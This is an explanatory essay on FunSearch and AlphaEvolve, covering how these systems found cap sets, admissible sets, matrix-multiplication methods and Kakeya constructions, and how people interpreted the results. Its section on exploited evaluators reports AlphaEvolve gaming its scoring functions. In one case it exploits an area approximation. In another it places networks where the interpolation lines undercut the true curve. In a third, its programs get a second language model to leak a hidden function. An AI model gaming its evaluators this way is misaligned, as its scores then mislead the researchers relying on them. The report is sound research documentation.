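FunSearch starts from a program that people wrote, as Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues explain in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Most of this program is a fixed skeleton. It scores each vector with a priority function, goes through the vectors from highest score to lowest, and adds each one that does not complete a line with two vectors already in the set. FunSearch changes only the priority function.

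The first priority function gives every vector a score of 0, so the skeleton takes the vectors in numerical order. The result is exactly the set of vectors without a 2, because any vector that contains a 2 completes a line with two earlier vectors, made by replacing its 2s with 0s and with 1s. For example, (2, 1) completes a line with (0, 1) and (1, 1). In eight dimensions, the search therefore starts from a cap set of 256 vectors. A better function can be very short. In three dimensions, the cap set grows from 8 vectors to 9 with a function that returns 1 if the last entry equals a² + b² modulo 3, where a and b are the first two entries, and 0 otherwise.

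FunSearch improves the function by repeating four steps.

1. It picks two earlier functions from a database, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts them in a prompt as version 0 and version 1, with the better one second, and adds the heading of an unwritten version 2. A language model writes the rest.
3. An evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function, checks that the result is a cap set and counts its vectors.
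4. If the program finishes within 30 seconds and its result is valid, it goes into the database with its score.

FunSearch divides its database into ten separate populations, called islands, so that one early success doesn't take over the search. Every four hours, it clears the five worst islands and restarts each with a copy of one of the best programs from a surviving island.

The language model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 for writing code, and it had no extra training on these problems. The published results took on the order of a million samples from it. People supplied the representation, the evaluator and most of the search procedure, and the model proposed changes to the programs. A program that generates 512 vectors also partly describes them, so readers can learn more from it than from a list of the vectors.

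### The records

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. It succeeded in only 4 of 140 runs, according to the supplement to the FunSearch paper. In three to seven dimensions, FunSearch matched the largest known sizes.

Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum size grows with the number of dimensions. The product construction joins every vector of one cap set to every vector of another, which gives a cap set in the combined dimensions. Repeating it with a cap set of size s in d dimensions gives cap sets whose size grows by a factor of s^(1/d) per dimension. This factor is 512^(1/8) ≈ 2.181 for the new record and 2.172 for the old one. Both are lower than the 2.196 from the 112-vector cap set in six dimensions, so the record by itself did not improve the best known growth rate.

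The best bounds use a more elaborate way of combining cap sets. Yves Edel published it in 2004, building on work by Calderbank and Fishburn. In *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets*, Tyrrell (2022) used it to build a cap set in 56,232 dimensions, which raised the lower bound on the growth rate to 2.2180.

These constructions need a plan for combining small cap sets, called an admissible set. It consists of vectors in which each entry says which of three small cap sets to use in one block of dimensions. The sets in FunSearch's search have three properties:

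- every vector has the same number, w, of non-zero entries;
- no two vectors have their zeros in exactly the same positions;
- for any three vectors there is a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and something else.

A set is full if it has a vector for every possible arrangement of the zeros, and mathematicians write a full set as I(n, w). For example, {012, 120, 201} is a full I(3, 2). The full I(12, 7) has 792 vectors, and FunSearch found one, which raised the bound to 2.2184. After people noticed the symmetry, FunSearch found a full I(15, 10) and then a set of 237,984 vectors with n = 24 and w = 17, about 69% of the full size.

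Others have since improved the bound. *X-evolve* (2025), which also searches with language models, reached 2.2203. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) still gave 2.2203 as the record in June 2026. Before then, Ellenberg, a co-author of the FunSearch paper, had said in a talk that Eric Naslund had beaten FunSearch's bound. Naslund announced 2.22175 in September 2026. *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) claims a much larger improvement.

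| Lower bound on growth rate | Source | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2101 | Calderbank and Fishburn | 1994 |
| 2.2173 | Edel | 2004 |
| 2.2180 | Tyrrell | 2022 |
| 2.2184 | FunSearch, I(12, 7) | 2023 |
| 2.2194 | FunSearch, symmetric I(15, 10) | 2023 |
| 2.2202 | FunSearch, symmetric set with n = 24 | 2023 |
| 2.2203 | *X-evolve* | 2025 |
| 2.2217 | Naslund | 2026 |
| 2.2292 | Lu (preprint) | 2026 |

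Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe their improvement as the largest in 20 years, but it is small. The guaranteed size doubles relative to Tyrrell's only about once every 700 dimensions. The best upper bound is 2.756, so FunSearch closed about 0.4% of the gap between the lower and upper bounds. Lu's improvement on Naslund is more than three times as large as FunSearch's on Tyrrell, but it comes from a single-author preprint with a long computer-checked certificate and needs independent checking.

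### What each part contributed

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested which parts of FunSearch mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time. They ran each version five times, searching for the full I(15, 10), which has 3,003 vectors.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 |
| One earlier function in the prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 |
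| No evolution, only the starting prompt | 0 |
| No skeleton for the evolved part | 0 |
| StarCoder, an open language model, instead of Codey | 0 |
| Random changes instead of a language model | 0 |

The success counts alone are weak evidence. If two versions were equally good and had two successes between them in ten runs, the first version would have both successes 22% of the time. The average size of the largest set found is more informative, and removing evolution or the skeleton reduced it the most. Even the version "without a skeleton" kept a good deal of human help. Its program had to list the candidate vectors in order, but a greedy procedure still built the set from the list. By then, people had also restricted every version to searching for symmetric sets.

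The random changes inserted, deleted or altered operations in the code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had adjusted these changes so that, in principle, they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run fell at least 240 vectors short of the full set. The best run still reached 92% of the full size, which was better than the researchers had expected, and they credit the skeleton and the evolution for this result.

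The language model's main advantage was speed. Davis's *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) gives figures, obtained from one of FunSearch's developers, for its best run. The first function was 1,161 vectors short of the full set. The gap fell to 468 after 840 calls to the model, 75 after 88,548 calls, and zero after 1,732,100. Random changes took more than a million programs to get within 800 vectors of the full set. Codey evidently proposed far better edits, although that could be because it had learned how people write code rather than any mathematics.

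### A pattern in the positions

People found the symmetry in a program for I(12, 7), where FunSearch was not restricted to symmetric sets. The priority function goes through the 12 entries of a vector, numbered 0 to 11, and adjusts the score based on their values. Apart from looking up entries, it uses the position number only through its remainder after division by 4. Positions 0, 4 and 8 all have remainder 0, so the function treats them alike.

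It also compares each entry only with the entries 4 or 8 places before it. In Python, a negative position counts from the end of the list, so in this list of 12 entries, the entry 4 places before position 0 is at position 8. Positions 0, 4 and 8 therefore form a ring, and the 12 positions fall into four such rings.

In the first version of the function, each 1 in the ring 0, 4, 8 lowers the score by 1, and a 1 that follows another 1 in the ring lowers it by a further 0.545. Rotating the entries within a ring never changes the score, so the function subtracts 2.545 for (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1).

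This does not guarantee that the finished set is symmetric, because the greedy procedure might add one vector and then have to reject its rotated versions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues checked the set and found that rotations within any ring left it unchanged.

To get a more readable program from FunSearch, they had also changed the score, subtracting a millionth of a point for each rejected vector that had a higher priority than some accepted one. They reasoned that a function is easier to understand if it describes the set closely and leaves little for the skeleton to filter out. The new function was longer but showed the rings more clearly. People had decided what would count as readable and written it into the evaluator before they read the final program.

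They called an admissible set symmetric if its positions divide into groups of three and rotating the entries within any group leaves the set unchanged. For example, the set {012, 120, 201} is symmetric. The set {022, 102, 110} is also a full I(3, 2), but it isn't symmetric because rotating 022 gives 202, which isn't in the set.

They then rewrote the skeleton to search only for symmetric sets, which sharply reduced the number of candidates. Each group of three now needs one of seven codes, standing for 000, 001, 002, 012, 021, 111 or 222, and the skeleton fills in the rotations.

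| Search for I(15, 10) | Any admissible set | Symmetric sets only |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 3,075,072 vectors | 2,432 words of five codes |
| Needed for a full set | 3,003 vectors | 101 words |

Without the restriction, FunSearch did not find a full I(15, 10). A conventional solver, which treats the problem as a large set of logical constraints, found I(9, 5) unaided and I(11, 7) with extra constraints that Tyrrell had devised by hand. FunSearch found I(12, 7) unaided. Reaching I(15, 10) and the bound of 2.2202 depended on a new representation, which people supplied after reading a program FunSearch had written.

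By the criteria for a new frame, this counts as a modest extension. The term applies to many sets besides the one that prompted it, and it makes them much shorter to write down. It also led to a new question about which n and w allow symmetric full sets. They exist for every w below n when n is 3, 6, 9 or 12. The standard of success and the surrounding theory of admissible sets stayed the same. The language model's parameters never changed, and the next search used the symmetry only because people had put it into the skeleton.

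### Insight or a preference for tidy code

Three of the five unrestricted runs found a full I(12, 7), and all three sets were symmetric. Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of full I(12, 7) sets are symmetric and take the result as a sign that FunSearch tends to exploit symmetry.

The figure counts relabelled versions of a set as separate sets. Exchanging 1s and 2s throughout one position leaves a set admissible, so with 12 positions, every full set has 2¹² = 4,096 versions. A symmetric set stays symmetric in the same groups only if all three positions of a group are exchanged together, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 versions. For any one choice of groups, at most 16 in 4,096 full sets, or 0.4%, can therefore be symmetric. But the 4,096 versions differ only in which symbol is called 1 and which 2, so the percentage is a poor measure of how rare the underlying structure is.

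In the smallest example, only 2 of the 56 full I(3, 2) sets (3.6%) are symmetric. If relabelled versions count as the same set, there are 7 different sets, and one of them (14%) has a symmetric version.

FunSearch always arrived at the version with the tidy labels, probably because it searches through programs. A loop that applies one rule to many positions is short, and it tends to treat those positions alike. To produce an untidy version of the same set, a program would have to record which positions have exchanged labels. FunSearch is more likely to pick shorter programs for its prompts, and its language model was trained on code written by people, which often uses loops.

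Romera-Paredes and colleagues give much the same explanation. They suggest that FunSearch, loosely speaking, looks for solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Davis objects that about 40 lines of code could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility, so a search for the shortest program would end there. He is right about the formal definition, but FunSearch's time limit and fixed skeleton both exclude that program. His objection doesn't apply to a bias toward short programs that also run quickly. He is also right, however, that nobody has measured how strong the language model's bias is.

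An experiment could separate the two explanations. Before each run, researchers could secretly swap 1s and 2s at randomly chosen positions inside the evaluator. The number of full sets would stay the same, but short loops would no longer produce the symmetric ones. If FunSearch depends on tidy code, it should do much worse. A mathematician who understood the symmetry could look for the swapped positions and undo the change.

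Ellenberg's observations also suggest that tidy code explains the symmetry. He reports that FunSearch seems to learn that the order of the positions doesn't matter in the cap set problem, but not that the problem has many more symmetries. Any reversible linear change of coordinates turns a cap set into another cap set of the same size. For example, replacing each (x, y) with (x + y, y) turns the four vectors without a 2 into (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), which also contain no line. In eight dimensions, there are 40,320 ways to reorder the positions and about 2 × 10³⁰ linear changes of coordinates. A Python loop over positions naturally expresses the symmetry under reordering, but there is no equally simple way to express the symmetry under linear changes.

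According to Ellenberg, FunSearch also did not learn the product construction. The search space included it, since a priority function could return 1 if both halves of a vector belong to a good four-dimensional cap set and 0 otherwise. Romera-Paredes and colleagues count this as a strength, because FunSearch beat the record of 496 without anyone teaching it how to combine cap sets. Both descriptions are fair, because FunSearch found a larger cap set than the standard method had produced but did not find the method itself, which any student of the problem learns early and can apply in every dimension.

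Some of FunSearch's other programs do work beyond the cases that produced them. In online bin packing, a program must put each item into a container before it sees the next one, using as few containers as possible. On one family of test problems, FunSearch's rule used 0.68% more containers than a theoretical minimum with 5,000 items and 0.03% more with 100,000. The usual rule, which picks the fullest container with room for the item, used 3.98% and 3.79% more. Several of FunSearch's rules pick the fullest container only if the item fits very tightly, and otherwise leave a larger gap that a later item can fill. This is a procedure, unlike the list of squares in the Möbius example, and people could easily put it into words.

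### Reflections and the Hill cap

People also found structure in the 512 vectors, partly by luck. A cap set has no order, but FunSearch's program adds its vectors by priority. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that the first 128 vectors added contained no zeros, the next 256 had four non-zero entries each, and the last 128 had five.

There are 2⁸ = 256 vectors without zeros in eight dimensions, so exactly half of them were in the set. To find out which half, the researchers returned to the code. With the positions numbered 0 to 7, the priority depends on whether the entries match in positions 1 and 7, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5. They called each match a reflection and found that the set contains exactly the zero-free vectors with at least two reflections. The count agrees, because each pair matches in half of these vectors, and half of the eight possible patterns of matches have two or three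 matches.

The researchers also used reflections, with a few more conditions, to describe the other 384 vectors. The construction looked very similar to the Hill cap, the set of 112 vectors in six dimensions that Raymond Hill described in 1973. The Hill cap also contains half of the vectors without zeros, 32 of 64, selected by the number of reflections. The researchers suggested studying whether such constructions extend to higher dimensions.

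Holden (2026), in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, now explains the similarity. His method, which he calls a reflection lift, uses a different kind of reflection: exchanging 1s and 2s in two chosen positions. In suitable coordinates, this leaves the Hill cap unchanged. The lift replaces the two positions with four new ones. It makes 8 copies of each of the 16 vectors that have zeros in both chosen positions, and 4 copies of each of the other 96:

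8 × 16 + 4 × 96 = 512

The result is FunSearch's cap set after a linear change of coordinates, the kind of symmetry that FunSearch did not learn. Holden proves that the lift always turns a suitable cap set into another cap set. Applying it to a cap set of 236 vectors in seven dimensions gives one of 1,104 vectors in nine dimensions, which beats the previous record of 1,082 that FunSearch had matched. In eight dimensions, 512 is still the largest size in Holden's table.

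The lift makes FunSearch's discovery look less like a departure from earlier mathematics, since the set is a close relative of one from 1973. It also shows that the discovery was useful. Holden's new set in nine dimensions contains two copies of the 512 vectors in different coordinates, and Lu uses a projection of the same vectors as an ingredient in the new bound on the growth rate. In both cases, people reused the set itself. A person developed the general method three years later, although GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model than Codey, assisted Holden with computation, code and writing.

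### What the language model was told

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, argues that the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. His main objection is that the language model receives two priority functions and writes a third without any information about the problem or the rest of the program. Even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability, he argues, could not use that ability under these conditions. He concludes that FunSearch's success provides no evidence about the model's knowledge of mathematics or its ability to reason.

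He may slightly overstate how little the model knew. In the published skeleton for cap sets, the priority function has a comment about ranking elements to add "to the cap set", and Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch may use such comments. A model trained on text about cap sets could have recognised the term. But the symmetry appeared in the admissible set problem, where the comment refers only to "the set".

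The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also believe that the model makes little use of context about the problem, and they describe it as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas". They credit the combination of the model, the skeleton, the evolution and the evaluator with producing results that nobody had found before. Davis's argument shows that the mathematical understanding was not in the language model, but this doesn't make the results unimportant, and he says he can't judge their mathematical significance.

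Human knowledge did not always help, either. Ellenberg, who had proved the upper bound of 2.756 with Dion Gijswijt, tried starting FunSearch from priority functions he had chosen carefully, and it did no better. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report that letting the priority function take into account which vectors were already in the set also did not help. This is some evidence against one version of Davis's suggestion that a more sophisticated skeleton might work better, though he also proposed other search methods.

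Davis considers the exchange between FunSearch and the mathematicians the most interesting part of the project. The paper says "we" noticed the symmetry, but Davis credits Ellenberg, and jokingly gives him 99.99% of the credit for the exchange. FunSearch wrote a program with the symmetry in it, and because the program was readable code, a person was able to recognise the symmetry as a property worth looking for elsewhere. Ellenberg hopes to make systems like FunSearch a tool for working mathematicians, who could then look for such patterns in their own problems.

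People also named the new quantity in an earlier collaboration between DeepMind and mathematicians, which Davis lists among AI's previous contributions to mathematics. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies and colleagues trained a neural network to use measurements of a knot's geometry to predict its signature, a whole number that comes from algebra. The network predicted the signature well, and further analysis showed that three of the measurements mattered most. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope, and conjectured how it relates to the signature. They found counterexamples to their first conjecture and then proved a corrected version. Because the network's output was a prediction without a formula, they had to supply more of the description than the readers of FunSearch's code did.

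## AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can rewrite whole programs and use advice written in plain English. FunSearch's language model rewrote one short function and was given almost no information about the problem. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced AlphaEvolve in a 2025 white paper, *AlphaEvolve*. Later that year, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues reported its results on 67 problems, including the ones where it failed, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. One member of the group, the Fields medallist Terence Tao, went on to prove new theorems from some of the results.

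### What changed and what people still supply

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's basic loop of modifying, scoring and selecting programs. The white paper compares the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites | one function of up to 10–20 lines | a whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Time to score a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |
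| Calls to the language model | millions | thousands |
| Larger language models | no benefit | better results |
| Prompt contains | earlier programs | earlier programs, explanations and feedback |

Davis's objection that the language model had no chance to use mathematical knowledge therefore doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve. In one test, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a function that would score well on a hidden measure, and told AlphaEvolve only that the measure had something to do with number theory. The measure was a lower bound on how many primes there are, where 1 is the best possible value. Cut-off versions of the Möbius function score well, and AlphaEvolve recognised that this function was important. It scored 0.938, below the 0.993 that Sylvester's much older bound achieves. The Möbius function was almost certainly in the language model's training data, so AlphaEvolve was recognising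 a human concept rather than forming a new one.

People still pose the problem. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, users write a description of the goal, a simple first program and usually the evaluator. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, describes the same division of work. Setting up an experiment is quick for someone who already knows what to ask for. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

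### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way of multiplying two 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating each 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

For more than 50 years, nobody found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications, except in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, for which an earlier DeepMind program found a method with 47. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that uses complex numbers. The saving grows when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. Matrices with 1,024 rows and columns have five levels of blocks, so the number of multiplications falls from 49⁵ (about 282 million) to 48⁵ (about 255 million), or by about 10%.

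AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices turned out not to need complex numbers, though they had looked like its new ingredient. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas and Pernet (2025) found a change of coordinates that rewrites the method using only rational numbers. The new version works in every number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix, which had reduced the number of multiplications from 66 to 63. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) refines the 48-multiplication method.

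This is a strong result within Strassen's frame. People had already decided to count multiplications, to allow only methods that still work when the entries are themselves matrices, and to apply such methods repeatedly. AlphaEvolve found a better method of the kind they were looking for.

### Searching for one answer or for a rule

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in two ways. In search mode, it evolves programs that search for constructions rather than produce one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Successful programs tend to explore widely early in a run and make fine adjustments later.

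In Wiggins's terms, AlphaEvolve now supplies part of T, the technique for moving through the space. The technique can matter more than computing power. In one problem, the goal is to place as many points as possible on a three-dimensional grid with no five on a sphere or plane. An earlier AI-assisted search used fast graphics processors. AlphaEvolve ran on slower ordinary processors but found larger sets for grids of side 7 to 10, apparently because it tried thousands of unusual search methods until one worked.

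However, search mode makes the results harder to read. A search-mode program describes only how to look for something, whereas FunSearch's program described the cap set itself. One of AlphaEvolve's best results in this mode is a function with 50,000 steps, so irregular that it is difficult even to plot.

In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write a program that works for every size of a problem, and the program's score is an average over many sizes. A successful program is therefore a candidate for a general rule. Georgiev and colleagues found that the mode worked better when they showed AlphaEvolve solutions only for small cases, perhaps because this steers it toward simple patterns.

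A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows the difference between fitting the tested cases and finding the general rule. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n×n grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. An easy arrangement uses 2n − 2 tiles, but when n is a perfect square, n + 2√n − 3 are enough. For the 2,025×2,025 grid in the competition, this is 2,112 tiles instead of 4,048.

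The instructions called for a program that works for all n, but the evaluator scored programs only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement for all perfect squares, but the program that Georgiev and colleagues plot performs inconsistently on other sizes. Sometimes AlphaEvolve reached the right answer without identifying the principle behind it. Such a program, like the short list of squares that fails at 121, can look like a general rule until someone tests it on a case the evaluator left out.

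### How the problems turned out

The survey numbers 65 of its problems and ends with two puzzle experiments. Going through the numbered ones gives roughly this count.

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Improved on the best known result in at least one case | 24 |
| Matched the best known result, or found no counterexample | 30 |
| Fell short of the best known result | 8 |
| No clear result | 3 |

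Some of the 30 matches were on problems that mathematicians had already solved completely, so no improvement was possible. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) nevertheless lists the Olympiad tiling problem, whose answer was already known, among AlphaEvolve's improvements.

The improvements also vary a great deal in size.

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
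|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere of equal size in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Points on a 64×64 grid without an isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Upper bound on Erdős's minimum overlap constant | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |
| Upper bound on the constant for difference bases | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Lower bound on an exponent comparing sums with differences | 1.0598 | 1.1219 |

Some of these records may be hard to beat, but others were soon beaten. For another problem about sums and differences of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve used a set of 54,265 numbers to raise a lower bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584. Mathematicians then raised it to 1.1731 with methods closer to those used for the original bound.

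### Kakeya sets

Georgiev and colleagues took the Kakeya set problem furthest, from a program to a computer-checked proof. Each point is a list of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by p. A Kakeya set is a set of these points that contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to find how small such a set can be.

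For p = 3 in two dimensions there are nine points, and the smallest Kakeya set has seven. Any two points can be left out, because each direction has three parallel lines and two missing points lie on at most two of them. If three points are missing, some direction has a missing point on each of its three lines.

In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Let S be the set of all squares, including 0, so that S = {0, 1, 4} when p = 5. The main part of the construction consists of the points

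(x, (a + b)/2 − x² − g, (a − b)/2)

where x is any number, a and b are in S, and g = (p − 1)/4. It works by completing the square. Take a line whose points are (t, A + ct, B + dt). The line lies in the main part if these two expressions are squares for every t:

t² + (c + d)t + A + g + B

t² + (c − d)t + A + g − B

For any direction (1, c, d), we can choose A and B so that the first expression equals (t + (c + d)/2)² and the second equals (t + (c − d)/2)². A second part, inside the plane x = 0, covers the remaining directions in the same way. For p = 5, the main part has 45 points and the second part has 17, but they share 9, so the whole set has 53 of the 125 points. The argument works for any value of g, which affects only how much the parts overlap.

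AlphaEvolve produced this set as a program. Deep Think, a Google DeepMind reasoning system, derived a formula for the set's size and proved it. Georgiev and colleagues compared the formula with the sizes they had computed for several primes, then used AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People supplied the representation and evaluator, as usual, but machines produced both the result and its description, which people had to provide for move 37, the chess concepts and FunSearch's symmetry.

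Even so, it is hard to find a new idea in AlphaEvolve's construction. Its size has the same first two terms as the best previous construction, p³/4 + 7p²/8, so AlphaEvolve improved only the smaller terms. In four dimensions, after trivial changes of variable, AlphaEvolve's set differs from the previous one only within a three-dimensional part of the space. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, and they regard the result as a great example of finding deep structure. However, the language model's training data may have included that paper or similar constructions.

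Deep Think's proof in four dimensions involves elliptic curves, which explain why the error in the formula grows like p^(3/2), so the result provides an explanation as well as a record. The proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so people checked it by hand.

### Nikodym sets

A Nikodym set has the slightly different property that every point in the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. *New Nikodym set constructions over finite fields* (Tao, 2025) describes what AlphaEvolve, Deep Think and people each contributed to a new result about such sets.

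It helps to start with the whole space and ask how much we can remove. In three dimensions, with q numbers to choose from for each coordinate, each point has about q² lines through it. A typical surface contains about q² points. Suppose we remove k surfaces and each misses a fraction δ of the lines. Then about q² × δᵏ lines through a point survive, and we need at least one. This allows k to be as large as

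k ≈ 2 log q / log(1/δ)

A quadratic surface, such as a sphere, misses about half of all lines. Surfaces of higher degree miss between a third and three eighths, and the fraction approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as the degree grows. Removing the same number of points at random also misses each line with probability about e⁻ᵏ, which corresponds to δ = 1/e. Quadratic surfaces should therefore allow us to remove more points than higher-degree surfaces or random removal would.

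The argument developed in stages.

| Construction | Source | Size in three dimensions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove eight particular surfaces | AlphaEvolve | q³ − 8q² | numerical evidence and an AI-written proof |
| Remove many surfaces of that kind | Deep Think | q³ − 2q² log q | plausible argument |
| Remove points at random | people | q³ − 2q² log q | proved |
| Remove random quadratic surfaces | people | q³ − 2.89q² log q | conjecture |
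| Remove quadratic surfaces, then repair the set | Tao | q³ − 2.44q² log q | proved |

The third row shows that AlphaEvolve's surfaces were not needed for the bound Deep Think derived from them, since random removal gives an equally good bound with an easier proof. The new idea, to use only quadratic surfaces, came from people reading Deep Think's estimate of how often a surface misses a line.

Deep Think then found a flaw in the quadratic version. A line through a point on a quadratic surface usually meets the surface a second time, so the removed points tend to lack a suitable line. Tao fixed this by adding some random points back and repairing the few remaining failures by hand. He says these changes did not come from any AI tool. He also found a way to use the symmetries of the problem instead of advanced algebraic geometry. His theorem shows that purely random sets are not the best possible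 in this setting, but he couldn't prove the stronger bound in the fourth row.

AlphaEvolve's surfaces therefore played much the same role as FunSearch's program for admissible sets. In both cases, a person examined the output and found a principle that the system had not isolated, though with AlphaEvolve a second machine did part of the examining.

In two dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that matches the best known size when q is a perfect square. The mathematician Ferdinand Ihringer later pointed out that it is a special case of a known construction. AlphaEvolve also needed a hint. At first it found only sets of size q² minus some multiple of q log q. When the prompt mentioned that q² − q^(3/2) was possible, it immediately found much better sets and eventually reached that size, so knowing how good an answer could be was evidently a large part of the problem.

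### Results that changed the question

The clearest case of AlphaEvolve changing what people asked came from a search that didn't go as they expected. A polynomial of degree n has n roots, and its derivative has n − 1. Mathematicians wanted to know which pairs of numbers (α, β) guarantee that

F ≤ α × R + β × Q²

whenever the roots sum to zero. Here F is the sum of the fourth powers of the sizes of the derivative's roots, while R and Q are the sums of the fourth powers and squares of the sizes of the original roots.

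Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew all the pairs, and asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all the others, but it could not rule out some of them. For n = 5 and β = 0, they expected α to be at least 0.6, but AlphaEvolve's results suggested that about 0.543 was enough.

Georgiev and colleagues examined AlphaEvolve's polynomials and realized they had overlooked the condition that the roots sum to zero. An α of 0.6 is needed only if all the roots have the same size. In the key case the roots are also real, so each of the five would have to be r or −r for some nonzero number r, and five such numbers can't sum to zero. Georgiev and colleagues conjectured two sharper inequalities, which the mathematician Tang later proved with a new approach based on interpolation.

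Other researchers have therefore used this result. It also prompted a question that nobody in the group had been asking, by showing that people had misapplied their own frame. The problem already contained all the terms needed to state the correct answer.

AlphaEvolve's results on the arithmetic Kakeya problem also pointed towards a general theorem. The problem asks how much information certain combinations of two random quantities can give about another combination. AlphaEvolve improved one lower bound from 1.612 to 1.668, and Georgiev and colleagues then ran it on hundreds of versions of the problem together. Many of the solutions looked like bell curves restricted to whole-number points, which inspired them to prove how the best constant behaves for a family of cases. AlphaEvolve's examples directly suggested the lower bound, and people guessed the matching upper bound and proved it with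 existing methods.

### Exploited evaluators

AlphaEvolve optimises the score, so its solutions can exploit any gap between the score and the problem. In the first problem the group tried, the evaluator approximated areas under a curve. AlphaEvolve proposed wildly irregular functions for which the approximation was wrong, and received impossibly high scores.

A subtler case was the problem of finding the fewest triangles a network can have when it contains a given fraction of all possible links. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network's fraction of triangles against its fraction of links, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. Smaller areas scored better.

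The true curve bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line between them passes below it. For example, a large network with half of all possible links can contain zero triangles, and one with two thirds of the links can have as few as 22.2% of the possible triangles. The line between these two points gives 11.1% at the halfway mark, but the true minimum there is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve came to place its networks where the straight lines cut off the most area, and its total area fell below the true minimum.

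Georgiev and colleagues noticed the exploit because they already knew the optimal curve. They replaced the straight lines with a rule that never goes below the true minimum, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the right answer. An open problem has no known optimum to compare with, so a result that exploits the evaluator could look like a discovery. For many constructions, people can rule this out afterwards with an exact check.

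The group also had AlphaEvolve write programs that could question a second language model about a hidden function. The second model was supposed to answer only simple questions, but the best programs phrased theirs so that it revealed the function, for instance by repeating the formula while explaining whether the function was periodic. Restricting the answers to "yes" and "no" stopped this, but many answers were wrong.

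A correct score can still be misleading. On a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve seemed to beat a known growth rate for primes around a billion. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets and would be negligible for very large ones.

### Advice and the limits of the tool

AlphaEvolve always did much better with a user who was an expert on the problem than with one who wasn't. Georgiev and colleagues say it tries to get the most out of the advice in the prompt while keeping to the gist. Several of the problems show the benefit of the user's expertise.

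- For difference bases, AlphaEvolve could not beat the old record by itself. It did so after people gave it code for a classical construction by Singer.
- In a problem by Erdős about sequences of +1 and −1, it reached length 200 without help. With advice to try sequences that follow a multiplication rule, it reached 380 in the same time. The longest possible sequence has length 1,160.
- For the record of 112 points on the 64×64 grid, people had suggested an almost symmetric arrangement with most points near the edge.

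AlphaEvolve sometimes made progress without any hints, as when it raised the exponent comparing sums with differences from 1.0598 to 1.1219. On a similar problem, however, it did not find the best known construction, which uses a simplex (a many-dimensional version of a triangle), and reached only about 1.21 instead of 1.27. One of its record hexagon packings was also slightly asymmetric, and a person then improved it.

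AlphaEvolve searches for examples, so it can show that something exists but can't by itself prove that nothing better does. General language models have since proved results of both kinds. AlphaEvolve also performs poorly when small changes to a program don't change the score smoothly. In the search for seven cylinders that all touch one another, counting the contacts worked less well than measuring how far each pair was from touching, and people chose the better score.

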